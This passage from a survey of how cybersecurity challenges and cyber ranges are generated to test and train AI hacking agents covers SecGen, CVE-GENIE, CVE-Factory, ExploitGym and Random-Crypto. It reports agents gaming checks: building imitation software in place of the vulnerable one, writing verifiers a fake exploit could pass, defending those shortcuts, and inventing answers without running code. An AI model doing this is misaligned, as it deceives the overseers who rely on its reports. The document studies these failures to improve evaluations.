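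Together, the seven finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first reported 70 planted vulnerabilities and later corrected the number. In the 2024 semifinal, the competing systems found 37% of the vulnerabilities and repaired 25%; DARPA (2024) gives the counts as 22 and 15.

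The 86% combines results from several systems, so even the best one may have fallen well short of it. Many individual failures also had little to do with how hard the bugs were. The systems that finished second and third both stopped working partway through the 143-hour final.

To judge how hard the planted bugs were to find, Zhang, Park and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on them for up to six hours at a time, under better conditions than the contestants had. It found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The organisers had made some of these bugs easy on purpose, because they wanted to test repair more than discovery. The contestants found 22 of the 29 bugs that the fuzzer missed, which is better evidence of what language models added. For 15 of those 22, however, the task pointed the contestants' systems to a recent change in the code,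 so they had much less code to search.

Some bugs planted by hand still looked artificial. At least three were contest-style backdoors labelled with the word "flag", which a system could repair by deleting them.

The systems also found natural vulnerabilities, which nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of them shortly after the final, and Zhang, Park and colleagues list 25 in ten projects. Bundt and colleagues' fuzzers had found none, but the results are hard to compare because the programs and tools differed. Nobody knows how many natural vulnerabilities those projects contain, so neither count gives a success rate like the one for planted bugs.

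## 2016–2026: generating whole networks from descriptions and constraints

LAVA and the AI Cyber Challenge put bugs into single programs. Testing whether an attacker can move between machines requires a cyber range, which is much more work to build than a single challenge. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* argues that ranges with a fixed design also become easier for AI agents over time.

Efforts to automate the building of cyber ranges are older than AI hacking agents. *A Survey of Cyber Range Training Exercise Scenario Description Generation and Execution* found 107 relevant studies from 2010 to 2025. Automated tools vary from programs that only build an instructor's design to RangeFactory, an August 2026 system that chains real vulnerabilities into multi-step attacks.

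### Drawing vulnerable machines from a catalogue

*Security Scenario Generator (SecGen)* (Schreuders, Shaw and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that builds virtual machines (simulated computers) with randomly chosen flaws. The program has just over 100 modules. Twenty-four install vulnerabilities, 11 install reasonably secure services, and 11 set up features such as user accounts and firewalls. Another 45 generate content, such as company names, passwords and flags, and 13 encode or encrypt that content.

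An instructor writes a scenario file describing what each machine must contain. The default file specifies a Linux machine with two vulnerabilities, one that lets an outsider take over an ordinary user account and another that lets that user gain full control of the machine. SecGen picks at random among the modules that fit each description. It can also vary a module's settings and feed one module's output into another. For example, it can generate a flag, encode it and place the result on a badly configured file server.

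The size of the catalogue limits how much the machines can vary. The default file can produce at most 144 different pairs (12 × 12) from 24 vulnerability modules. A player who has learned to exploit every module can solve all 144 pairs.

People still have to write SecGen's vulnerability modules. Each one needs a script that installs the flaw and a file that lists the access an attacker needs, the access the flaw gives, a difficulty rating chosen by the module's author, and any software the flaw conflicts with. The file can also name a ready-made exploit, but Schreuders and colleagues describe no step that runs it against the finished machine.

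SecGen generated three machines for a one-day British contest among 59 students from ten universities. The best team found 18 of the 21 flags, and the worst found one. The three flags the best team missed may have been too hard or broken, or the team may have run out of time. Of the 21 students who answered a survey, 14 rated the difficulty as neither too easy nor too hard.

SecGen can also build small networks. For a course project, it generated a fictional company's network with a web server, an internal server and a desktop computer. Students had to break into the web server before they could attack the other two machines. SecGen filled the machines with random content and flaws, but the scenario's author decided how they fitted together.

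### What the author of a network still has to write

*CyRIS* (Pham, Tang and colleagues, 2016) automatically builds a cyber range designed entirely by the instructor, who lists the machines, software, accounts, firewall rules and simulated attacks in a text file. It then copies the machines for each trainee. It produced 30 copies of a two-machine network in about 14 minutes. It randomises only the trainees' login names and passwords, and supports only one layout, with all machines on a single shared connection.

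*Automating the Generation of Cyber Range Virtual Scenarios with VSDL* (Costa, Russo and Armando, 2020) describes software that lets users specify a network while leaving some details open. A specification might say that a phone has at most 8 GB of storage and runs either of two versions of Android. The software turns these statements into logical constraints, and a solver looks for values that satisfy all of them. If it succeeds, scripts build the network. If it fails, the requirements contradict each other or need more computing resources than are available. The solver only fills in the details left open, so a person still has to decide which machines, connections and vulnerabilities the network needs.

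*Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (Skandylas and Asplund, 2026) discusses ALPACA, a 2019 tool that chooses the vulnerabilities itself. The user gives a starting point, such as access to a database, and a goal, such as full control of the machine. ALPACA then finds combinations of vulnerabilities that lead from one to the other. People must first describe the vulnerabilities it can use, and it produces a single machine.

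### Listing every network that obeys the rules

Skandylas and Asplund wanted a single specification to produce many different networks. They list seven properties a generator should have. Users should be able to add new elements easily (extensibility) and reuse old ones without changing them (modularity). Exercises should be solvable, come in different sizes, take different amounts of effort, and vary in layout and content. The generator should use standard, widely supported software. The list does not include realism or freedom from shortcuts.

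The generator uses Alloy, a model finder, which lists every arrangement up to a chosen size that satisfies a given set of logical rules.

Their main example has three subsystems. For the parcel company, these could be the customer website, a tracking service made up of several small programs, and a login system. The specification says that the login system must exist alongside the other two, and that traffic may pass between the tracking service and the website. The generator translates the requirements for subsystems and their dependencies into Alloy's logic and adds general rules about valid networks. One rule requires a direct link between the routers of any two subsystems that depend on each other, so the login system's router must link to the other two. The rules neither require nor forbid a direct link between the website and the tracking service, so Alloy can list networks with and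 without one.

The generator fills in each subsystem the same way. The website needs a web server, a database and some client computers, and Alloy can choose between two programs for the server and two for the database. A person has already listed these programs' vulnerabilities, what an attacker needs to exploit each one, and what the attacker gains.

### Locks and keys in a three-part network

The generator then creates tasks for the attacker, using an idea from video games where players must find a key before they can enter a locked area. Here, a lock is a barrier such as a firewall rule, and a key is a password or other credential that gets the attacker past it.

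Suppose that all three of the parcel company's routers have links to one another. The generator might proceed as follows:

1. It picks a router at random, in this case the login system's, and places a lock across both of its links.
2. It temporarily removes the lock and the links that pass through it. This splits the network into two parts, with the website and the tracking service in one and the login system in the other.
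3. It picks the first part at random and makes the website the attacker's starting point. It hides the key in the tracking service, which the attacker can reach from there.
4. It puts the lock back and chooses a place for the final objective. It favours subsystems that contain neither the starting point nor the key, so it is likely to choose the login system.

The attacker now has to break into the website, move to the tracking service, find the credential and use it to reach the login system. If the generator had picked the other part in step 3, the starting point and the key would both have been in the login system, because that part contains nothing else. In a network with several locks, the generator always puts the next key in an area the attacker can already reach, so a key is never behind its own lock.

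The generator makes a similar check inside each subsystem. It starts with what the attacker can do on arrival, adds whatever those actions would make possible, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. It places keys and objectives only where this process shows the attacker can reach them. In one of Skandylas and Asplund's examples, obtaining the key takes five tasks and completing the objective takes three, with the first two tasks the same for both.

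### A path in the model and an attack on real machines

These algorithms guarantee that every exercise has a solution in the model. This guarantee is enough for Skandylas and Asplund's simulator, where an agent chooses actions such as exploiting a service or searching for a key, and the simulator determines whether they succeed. An agent can do well by planning carefully, without knowing how to write or run an exploit.

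The generator can also build the network from virtual machines. Skandylas and Asplund acknowledge that the guarantee then also requires that every vulnerability has a working exploit and that no exploit crashes a machine or cuts a connection the attacker needs later. Attacking the running machines would test both conditions, but the researchers report no such attack. Even if each step independently worked 95% of the time, a five-step attack would succeed only 77% of the time.

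The model also includes only vulnerabilities that someone has entered. To limit misuse, Skandylas and Asplund chose old operating systems and services that have long-known vulnerabilities and that few organisations are likely to still run. This makes the networks less realistic, and the old software may well have flaws missing from the model that would let an attacker get around a lock.

Skandylas and Asplund measured difficulty as the average number of tasks needed to complete every objective. For networks of 3 to 12 subsystems, this average depended on network size and the number of locks and objectives, so users can make an exercise longer by changing these settings. Length is probably part of difficulty, since Deng and colleagues found that agents often mismanage long attacks even when they have the necessary skills. But counting tasks gives the same weight to an exploit that takes a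 minute and one that takes a day. Skandylas and Asplund report no attempts by people or AI agents that would show how well the task count predicts solve rates.

The generator can produce 15,552 networks with five subsystems and about 11.5 million with twelve. There are 27 possible layouts with five subsystems and 19,974 with twelve, so each layout has exactly 576 networks in both cases. If the generator chose the contents of every subsystem separately, this ratio would rise as networks grew. The constant ratio suggests that it reuses the same 576 combinations of contents and that only the number of layouts grows. Each of the three types of subsystem has only six vulnerabilities.

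Skandylas and Asplund measured variety by comparing 100 networks statistically, and found large differences in structure and content. They did not test whether someone who had solved one network would find the next any harder. As with SecGen, an agent that can exploit everything in the catalogue already has most of the skills it needs, although it still has to find its way through a new layout.

They also prepared a dataset of 100,000 networks, which they promised to publish once their paper was accepted. Generation time rises faster than the number of networks. It took 46 seconds to generate 25 networks and almost 17 minutes to generate 125.

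### Language models that write the configuration

The tools described so far require someone to write a specification in a special format. *ARCeR* (Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write it instead. A user describes a network in ordinary language. The model looks up the relevant parts of CyRIS's documentation, writes the configuration file and submits it to a syntax checker. If the checker finds errors, the model tries again. Once the file passes, ARCeR can start the network.

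On ten simple requests, the model alone produced no usable files, even though the researchers had described CyRIS's syntax to it. It produced six with the documentation, and the full system, which also included the checker, produced all ten. Experts then wrote 20 more requests of increasing complexity. ARCeR completed 18 of them within three attempts, but only four on the first attempt.

A file with correct syntax can still describe the wrong network. Experts examined the 18 files and the resulting networks and found such errors in five. Three were minor, such as a changed username. In the other two, ARCeR had failed to set up something important to the exercise, such as a simulated attack or malware. An error like this could make an exercise unsolvable, for example if trainees had to find the missing malware. Overall, 13 of the 20 requests (65%) led to a network that ran and in which the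 experts found no errors.

The experts checked whether each network matched its request, but Lupinacci and colleagues don't report that anyone attacked one. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) note that the evaluation covered configuration and deployment but not realism, the variety of threats or training value. They consider validating generated ranges an open problem.

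In *AgentCyTE*, Rodriguez, Acosta and colleagues (2025) had language models write files for CORE, a network emulator. They checked each file against a schema, a formal description of the structure and values that CORE accepts. Most files failed at first. Giving the model the error message and asking for a correction didn't work well, because the model often repeated a correction that had already failed.

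AgentCyTE therefore asks the model for several different explanations of an error and a fix for each. It checks all the fixes, keeps the most promising one and records which kinds of fix worked. In the tests, it could try five fixes per round for up to six rounds. The table shows the share of files that passed with a single attempt, then with the repair loop for three kinds of task.

| Model | Single attempt | Minor edits, with loop | Moderate revisions, with loop | Full regeneration, with loop |
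|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 17% | 95% | 96% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 19% | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 28% | 99% | 97% | 94% |

The rules the system learned were mostly lists of permitted values. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models had picked up patterns from the corrections without understanding what the files meant. Current models would probably need fewer repairs, but a schema check cannot show whether a network is solvable, because a file can pass even if the flag is missing or a firewall blocks the only route to it.

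A case study illustrates the problem. Using AgentCyTE's manual settings, the researchers asked for five remotely exploitable vulnerabilities, including one related to SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input. Their description of the resulting 56-node network lists two vulnerable machines, and the database flaw lets an attacker bypass the login. AgentCyTE can test which machines can contact each other, which would reveal some blocked routes. Rodriguez and colleagues describe how a player should reach the flags, but they don't report that anyone did.

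### Searching a finished network for attack paths

In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) at the Singapore Armed Forces describe a system that automates attacks by searching an existing network for chains of exploits that work. They used it on a network of 46 machines and appliances that people had built for CIDeX 2025, a three-day exercise for cyber defenders. Experts had needed up to 30 person-months to design two attack paths for that exercise by hand.

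The researchers first tried two existing AI agents, both running Claude Sonnet 4.5, in three runs each of 2 to 5.5 hours. Both agents found machines and possible vulnerabilities, but one never broke in, and the other never got past the first machine it entered. Organisers who relied on these runs to validate the network might have wrongly concluded that it was unsolvable.

Unlike an outside attacker, AEGIS has administrator access to every machine. It uses this access to list the installed software and map the connections, then searches the internet for published exploits. An AI agent tries each exploit separately, from a machine in the same part of the network as the target, so that a firewall elsewhere can't make a working exploit appear to fail. To prove that an exploit worked, the agent must create a file in a particular place on the target. AEGIS then checks for the file rather than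 relying on the agent's report.

For each exploit that works, AEGIS records the access an attacker needs and the access they gain. It obtains this information by running the attack, whereas in Skandylas and Asplund's model a person writes it in advance. AEGIS then looks for a chain of exploits that leads from outside the network to a goal set by a human operator. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which balances following the most promising path against exploring others. It runs every step on the actual machines. One chain passed through several machines and ended with control of the server that manages the network's user accounts.

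Before the exercise, AEGIS also found open ports, default passwords and loose firewall rules that the network's builders had not intended. In a test of AI agents, any of these could have become a shortcut that running a reference solution would not reveal.

Tung and colleagues also used the exercise to compare AEGIS's attack paths with those written by people. They collected ratings from 75 participants, who did not know which paths came from AEGIS. The average ratings for learning, engagement, believability and challenge were almost identical, and statistical tests ruled out differences of more than half a standard deviation. However, the participants were defenders studying the traces of an attack, so their ratings don't measure how hard the paths would be for an attacker. The human-written attacks were also much larger, compromising 11 and 28 machines, compared with three and four for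 AEGIS's.

AEGIS is better at proving that an attack path exists than at ruling out shortcuts. It depends largely on published exploit code and did not find attacks that abuse the normal design of network protocols, although the human authors used such attacks heavily. Because each step takes 10 to 20 minutes, it also doesn't retry a failed exploit from the same position, even though a second attempt might succeed.

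Checking large numbers of generated networks this way would also be slow. At 15 minutes per step, running one five-step attack on each of Skandylas and Asplund's 100,000 networks would take 125,000 hours, or about 14 years of machine time, though many attacks could run in parallel. Since those networks share most of their parts, it would be faster to test each version of a subsystem once and run complete attacks on only a sample of the networks.

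## 2025–2026: language models rebuild old challenges and disclosed vulnerabilities

AEGIS looked for published exploits that worked on a network people had already built. Language models can also build the target themselves from published material, either by making an old contest challenge run again or by reconstructing the vulnerable system that a CVE entry describes.

There are many disclosed vulnerabilities to build challenges from. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), which describes environments for training cybersecurity models, starts from a pool of 343,214 CVE records. But a CVE record is mostly a short description of the flaw, its category and some links. According to *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (2026), public records usually identify the affected version, but not which other services the software needs or how to tell when the system is ready to attack.

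Suppose the parcel company sold its website software to other firms, and a CVE entry said that version 2.3 lets customers read each other's receipts. A generator would have to find version 2.3, install a compatible database, create customers and receipts, hide a flag in one receipt and write an exploit that obtains it. The entry may not help with the exploit, because advisories are meant to tell administrators what to update, and exploit code often stays confidential. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier project in which 43 people spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory vulnerabilities in Linux, or about ten hours per vulnerability.

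Some entries can't be turned into a working challenge. The old software may have disappeared, the version named in the entry may not be vulnerable, or the published exploit may not work. Feyospace therefore treats every entry as a hypothesis to check.

### CTF-Forge, file by file

Archived contest challenges are easier to rebuild because they come with their original files. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, took 658 challenges from an archive maintained at Arizona State University. These come from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025. There are 228 cryptography challenges and 163 binary exploitation challenges, but only 21 web challenges.

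The researchers' pipeline, CTF-Forge, first works out whether players need a server to attack or only files to download. It then gives a language model, DeepSeek-V3, the archive's description, a list of the files and any notes on hosting the challenge. The model writes up to three files:

- The container recipe lists the operating system, the software to install and the challenge files to copy in. It also creates a start-up script that connects the vulnerable program to the network. CTF-Forge's instructions warn the model not to copy in the archive's flag-checking files.
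- The service configuration opens the right network port and gives the server a name that players can use to reach it.
- The challenge file contains the name, the description, the list of files that players receive and the flag. The archive's notes are for people who want to host the challenge, so the model has to write a description for players.

For some challenges, the archive stores only a hash of a fixed flag, which lets a grader check answers without revealing the flag. Other challenges create a new flag each time the server starts.

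One of the researchers set up challenges by hand and found that each could take up to an hour. CTF-Forge averaged half a second per container. At those rates, all 658 challenges would take up to 16 working weeks by hand and about five and a half minutes with CTF-Forge. A language model can't write these files in half a second, so the average presumably reflects many jobs running in parallel.

### Environments that run but may not be solvable

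Zhuo and colleagues ran the pipeline three times. A script checked whether each container built and ran, and whether its service responded on the expected port. 650 of the 658 challenges passed in all three runs. The researchers also tried the programs in a tenth of the environments by hand.

The script did not try to obtain the flag, so the 650 passes show only that the environments run, not that they can be solved. Two language models together solved 274 of the 658 (42%), sometimes with hints from published solutions. The other 384 may be broken or too hard for those models.

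Some of the environments were probably broken. In one experiment, Zhuo and colleagues varied each environment's port numbers and file locations, added harmless extra code and changed the flags where possible. Over four attempts per challenge, DeepSeek-V3 solved 217 challenges when the environments varied and 156 when they stayed the same. The researchers think the variation discouraged agents from relying on incidental details, but they note that a fresh build can also remove a set-up error that had made the previous one unsolvable.

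The researchers also found four wrong flags in the archive itself. Agents repeatedly submitted the same answer, and the grader rejected it each time. In the three cases they describe in detail, solutions published elsewhere supported the agents' answers. An evaluator who trusted the grader would have counted these attempts as failures, as with picoCTF's Internet Inspection problem.

CTF-Dojo, the resulting set of environments, was built for training, where such faults do less harm than in testing. Zhuo and colleagues trained models only on recordings of successful attempts. An unsolvable challenge produces no such recording, so it wastes some computation but doesn't teach the model anything false. In a test, the same challenge would lower every model's score.

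The researchers trained three versions of Qwen3, an openly available model, on just 486 recordings. The largest version's average score on three existing sets of CTF challenges rose 9.9 percentage points, from 22.0% to 31.9%, while the two smaller versions each gained 5.6 points. On Cybench, the largest version's score rose from 5% to 17.5%, equivalent to solving seven of the 40 tasks instead of two. The models therefore learned skills from the rebuilt challenges that carried over to other challenges. This is good evidence that the 274 solved environments are useful for training, but it is little evidence about the 384 that nobody solved.

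### From a CVE entry to a working exploit

Ullah and colleagues built CVE-GENIE, which turns a CVE entry into a running system with an exploit. It divides the work among AI agents in four stages:

1. A program downloads the latest vulnerable version of the software, along with any advisory and patch. An agent summarises what the others need to know.
2. One agent reads the project's files and plans the installation, a second carries it out, and a third reviews the second one's logs.
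3. One agent writes an exploit or adapts a published one, and another reviews it.
4. One agent writes a verifier, a script that decides whether the exploit worked. A program runs the verifier, and another agent looks for weaknesses in it.

The verifier uses a flag, as CTF contests do. It prepares the target, runs the exploit unchanged, and prints the flag only if the exploit had the intended effect. One of the CVEs is in Lunary, a web application where a missing check let anyone delete stored datasets. For this CVE, the verifier adds a dataset, runs the exploit, and then checks whether the dataset is still in the database. Reproducing the CVE took 20 minutes and cost $1.68. The flaw is a logic error, like the parcel company's missing check, and LAVA could not insert errors of this kind.

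The reviewing agents are needed because the other agents take shortcuts. When an installation failed, the installing agent sometimes built a simplified imitation of the software. It also installed the newest version instead of the vulnerable one, or assumed without checking that a server had started. One early verifier accepted any output that contained the name of a particular error, so a fake exploit could have passed by printing that name.

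Ullah and colleagues tested the design on 15 CVEs that the full system reproduced reliably. Without its reviewing agents, the system reproduced eight and had more false successes. A single agent with the same tools reproduced none.

They then ran CVE-GENIE on 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, all in software with public source code. It reproduced 428 of them (51%), including 231 that had no published exploit. The average cost was $2.77 per CVE. If that average includes the failures, each success cost about $5.44. Both figures are far below the $15,000 per challenge in the Cyber Grand Challenge, though people had to write new programs for that contest. The researchers checked 50 of the successes by hand, and the agents alone checked the rest.

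### How many reported successes are real

A second system, *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of how far such checks can be trusted. It generates tasks in which an agent must repair a vulnerability rather than exploit it. Each task includes a stored repair and two sets of tests. The first set checks that the software works normally, and the second checks whether the vulnerability is still there. The software must pass the first set and fail the second before the stored repair is applied, then pass both afterward.

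Six agents produce each task. The first gathers information, the second writes the description, tests and repair, and the third builds the environment. The other three check that these parts work together and correct them if they don't. The agent that builds the environment can't see the tests, which stops it from faking the behaviour they test for.

CVE-Factory took an average of 48 minutes per CVE, while experts report taking 5 to 24 hours. The researchers first tested it on 215 CVEs that security experts had already reproduced. About 95% of its repairs passed the experts' tests in the experts' environments. Excluding cases where CVE-Factory's tests were stricter than the experts', 96% of the experts' repairs passed CVE-Factory's tests in its environments.

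Results were worse on 554 newer CVEs that no expert had prepared. CVE-Factory reported success on 499, but human reviewers rejected 187 of those, leaving 312, or 56% of the attempts. Luo and colleagues give a success rate of 66.2%, which excludes CVEs they consider impossible to reproduce.

The most common fault, in 94 cases, was using an imitation of the vulnerable software instead of the real software. In 42 of these, the real software was unavailable, for instance because its owner had deleted it or charged for it. In another 51 cases, the tests searched the source code for certain text instead of running an attack.

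Many of these faults began with the first agent. For one CVE, it decided the program was too complex and an imitation would do, and later agents went along with this. Even the final checking agent sometimes defended such choices. Luo and colleagues later tried a separate judge, but it also accepted the other agents' justifications and wrongly passed 16 of 70 cases. After they gave it a stricter checklist and told it to ignore those justifications, it agreed with human reviewers on 500 out of 500 CVEs.

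*VAST* (2026), which describes another system for building vulnerable environments, warns that a real program and a working exploit don't prove that the exploit uses the intended flaw. An audit of the system's scenarios led its developers to withdraw seven topics and keep five others only as simplified models. Running the exploit on a repaired version as well is a stronger check, because an exploit that still works there must be using something else. The pipeline in *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) rebuilds the vulnerable and repaired versions of software affected by old browser and Linux bugs, and keeps only the bugs that pass the checks on both.

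Verified tasks can also be hard to reuse. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) has agents write a program's missing files and grades the result in a fresh container, which has to rebuild the software and start its services. CVE-Factory's tasks had no separate scripts for these steps, so the benchmark's developers had to recover the commands from the container recipe and a recorded run of the stored repair.

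### Where the agents fail

*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2025) tested how well existing agents could reproduce web vulnerabilities. The researchers tried 20 agent systems on three CVEs, then gave the best three a set of 80 web CVEs. They had built and tested an environment for each CVE by hand, so they could test each stage separately by giving the agents correct results from the earlier stages.

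The agents did reasonably well on simple flaws in code libraries, but consistently failed on services that needed several components. They often ran exploit code but failed to trigger the vulnerability, because the configuration was wrong or they could not get past a login. When the researchers gave the agents incomplete login information, performance fell by more than a third.

CVE-GENIE reproduced 73% of the CVEs in libraries and frameworks, 45% of those in web applications and only 18% of those in desktop applications. A single command can often install an old version of a library, whereas a web application may need a database, user accounts and several settings. CVE-GENIE also works only through a command line, so it struggles with flaws that require someone to click through a web page. Most of the attempts that failed by exceeding the limit of $5 or 45 minutes involved poorly documented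 web applications.

Whether the components form a familiar combination matters more than how many there are. CVE-Factory did slightly better on tasks with two containers than on tasks with one, because 83% of the two-container tasks paired an application with a database in the usual way. It did worse on tasks with three or four containers than on tasks with one.

Better models and designs have already raised these rates. Luo and colleagues found that CVE-Factory succeeded on 28 of 31 sampled CVEs and CVE-GENIE on 15. CVE-GENIE dates from 2025 and uses two OpenAI models from that year, o3 and o4-mini.

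### ExploitGym: proven bugs without proven exploits

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) is a much harder test built from 898 real vulnerabilities. The agent receives an input that triggers a known bug, often just causing the program to crash. It must develop this into an exploit that runs code without permission and retrieves a flag. AutoCTF's developers had to turn crashes into exploits by hand.

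The researchers found vulnerabilities in three kinds of software:

- Ordinary programs supplied 520 instances from 161 open-source projects. Most came from an existing collection of bugs found by Google's automated testing service, with triggering inputs and patches. For bugs found in other ways, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the triggering inputs and people checked them. The researchers rebuilt every program without its memory-error detectors, which would have stopped it before an exploit could succeed.
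- V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, supplied 185. The researchers recovered triggering inputs from bug reports and from the tests that V8's developers added with each patch. They began with 403 candidates and kept those they could validate.
- The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, supplied 193. Some came from a Google programme that collects complete exploits. People and AI agents cut these down to inputs that only trigger the bug.

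Wang and colleagues also closed some obvious shortcuts. They removed V8 functions that could have read the flag from a file, and left out programs that already let users run system commands.

The researchers validated that the bugs are real, but most instances have no reference solution, and they acknowledge that some may be impossible to exploit. In their main tests, each agent had two hours per instance, with standard security protections switched off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 instances and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. All the models together, including some with six hours, succeeded on 239. Except where a complete exploit already existed, nobody knows which of the remaining 659 instances are very hard and which are impossible.

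The agents also obtained many flags by exploiting vulnerabilities other than the intended one. This was true of 90 of GPT-5.5's 210 flags and 69 of Mythos Preview's 226. Like LAVA's base programs, a rebuilt program can contain unknown flaws besides the intended one. Finding one of these takes skill, but it doesn't show how hard the intended flaw is.

Wang and colleagues therefore had AI judges decide which vulnerability each successful agent had used. Two researchers labelled 58 runs to test the judges. GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 56. In both of its mistakes, Claude credited an agent with using the intended bug when the agent had not. The score for Mythos Preview may be slightly too high, since Claude was the only judge of its runs.

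Evaluators can also use the protections to adjust difficulty without writing new challenges. When the researchers reran the solved instances with the protections on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21.

### More realistic targets, but public answers

Cybench lists deliberate flaws and tiny programs among the unrealistic features of contest challenges. Challenges that rebuild disclosed vulnerabilities largely avoid both. They can also serve as individual machines in a larger network, as in RangeFactory.

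The rebuilt vulnerabilities are mostly in open-source software that runs on Linux and installs easily, so they are not a representative sample of real ones. CVE-Factory's selection favoured CVEs with public exploits or patches and marked down those that needed special hardware or proprietary software. CVE-GENIE needed source code and succeeded most often with libraries.

Many rebuilt challenges also give the agent information about where to look, which it would not have with a real target. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) measures how much this helps, using 70 rebuilt web vulnerabilities. Agents exploited up to 90% of them when given accurate information about the target, but generally found only about half when they had to search for themselves.

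A June 2026 test restored some of the searching by making agents work out which service to attack. According to Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026), researchers gave 19 models general hacking tools and had them attack 300 servers built for the test. Each server ran a vulnerable service beside one secure service or, in a harder version, three. Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3% across the models. A generator could add secure services to any rebuilt vulnerability in the same way, though this would still leave out the defenders and monitoring found on real networks.

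The main drawback of rebuilding old challenges is that their solutions are often public. Zhuo and colleagues measured how much a published explanation helps, after removing any flags from the text. They found explanations for only 150 of their 658 challenges, but adding them raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solve rate from 36.2% to 46.4%, or about 67 more challenges. CVE-GENIE reproduced all 15 of its test CVEs when given the full public record, but only nine when given the description alone.

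Contamination can also be indirect. Luo and colleagues found that almost all models were worse at repairing CVEs published after the model's release than those published before it. Qwen3-Coder, for example, made its first successful edit after 6.4 steps on the older CVEs and 10.3 on the newer ones. The researchers think the models knew the older versions of the software well, even if they had not memorised the repairs. Changing a flag or a port number would not remove the advantage of this familiarity.

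A pipeline that takes 48 minutes per CVE lets evaluators keep switching to vulnerabilities newer than the models. Luo and colleagues do this with LiveCVEBench, a set of 190 tasks that they plan to keep updating. But their tasks use only CVEs that already have official patches, so an agent with internet access could look up the answer. Wang and colleagues blocked nearly all internet access and withheld the patches. They also point out that many of their instances have no complete exploit, which reduces contamination. But without one, nobody is sure that those instances can be solved. Other evaluators use altered challenges and live contests.

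## 2025–2026: programs and language models write new challenges

An agent can't look up the solution to a new challenge, because nobody has published one. But the generator has no existing challenge to copy, so it must supply the vulnerability, the flag and the proof that the challenge can be solved. In Random-Crypto, released in June 2025, an ordinary program does almost all of this. Later systems use a language model to write the vulnerable code.

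### Fifty families of cryptography puzzles

Muzsai and colleagues built Random-Crypto, a generator of cryptography challenges for training language models. It has 50 families of tasks. About 20 are classical ciphers and simple encodings, such as the Caesar cipher and Morse code. Most of the others use modern cryptography with a specific weakness, such as a key made from prime numbers that are too small, or a random number generator with a predictable starting value.

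The researchers sorted the families into three difficulty levels by judgement rather than by measured solve rates. A person can solve an easy challenge by hand within minutes, a medium one takes a short script, and a hard one takes advanced knowledge and sometimes outside tools.

To make an instance, the program picks a family, chooses a random key or other settings, generates a random flag and encrypts it. Every instance in a family is solved the same way, as in picoCTF's templated problems. A language model then writes a background story of at most 30 words, with a marker where the encrypted text will go. The model is given the cipher's name and sometimes its weakness, but it never handles the encryption, so it can't make the mathematics wrong. It can still affect the difficulty, because its instructions don't specify whether to name the cipher, and naming it saves the solver the work of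 recognising it.

An answer is correct only if it exactly matches the stored flag. The program chooses the flag before encrypting it, which rules out the wrong flags that CTF-Dojo took from its archive, but the challenge may still be unsolvable. For example, if a program encrypts a short random flag with a random substitution alphabet, the solver has no familiar words or letter patterns to work from unless the challenge includes more text.

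Muzsai and colleagues solved at least one instance of every family by hand and reviewed the ranges of the random settings. They validated all 50 test challenges this way, but not the 5,000 training challenges. Checking one instance per family would miss a fault that affects one instance in 13, like the one in picoCTF's grading script, 92% of the time. Because instances in a family are all solved the same way, 50 solving scripts could in principle have checked all 5,000.

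### What a model learned from them

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. In each of 250 steps, the model made eight attempts at each of four easy challenges and could run Python code up to four times per attempt. Training therefore used at most 1,000 different challenges.

A correct flag earned one point. The model could also earn up to 0.8 points without solving the challenge, by putting its answer in the right format, requesting the Python tool correctly and writing code that ran without errors. The training used only easy challenges because, when the researchers tried harder ones, correct flags were so rare that the models learned to earn only these smaller rewards.

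During training, the share of attempts that found the flag rose from 10% to 30%. Afterwards, the version trained without hints solved 88% of unseen easy challenges at least once in eight attempts, but only 24% in most of its attempts. One success in eight is a lenient standard, since a model with a 30% chance on every attempt would meet it 94% of the time. The size of the improvement is unclear, because the paper's introduction gives a starting score of 35% but its results table implies 10%.

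Some of the gain had little to do with cryptography. At first the model often wrote a working program and then made up an answer without running it. During training, the share of code that ran without errors rose from 39% to 56%, and the share of answers in the right format doubled to nearly 80%.

The researchers also tested the models on 120 picoCTF challenges from six categories. Two versions trained with hints scored 18%, up from 7% or 10% (the paper's table and text give different starting figures). The version trained without hints gained only one percentage point, although it had been the most consistent on the generated challenges. But 95 of the 120 challenges came with files that the agent could not process well, so this was a poor test of whether the skills carried over.

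A multiple-choice exam on cryptography is even harder to interpret. The best version answered 19% of the questions correctly at least once in eight attempts. Eight random guesses at a question with eight options would include the right answer 66% of the time, so the models' main problem was probably something other than a lack of cryptography knowledge.

These results show that enough of the challenges were solvable and correctly graded for a model to learn from them, but not that the challenges are realistic or that their difficulty levels are right. As a test, the set left little room for higher scores even in 2025. OpenAI's o3 solved 92% of the 50 test challenges at least once in eight attempts when it could run Python, compared with 34% for GPT-4.1.

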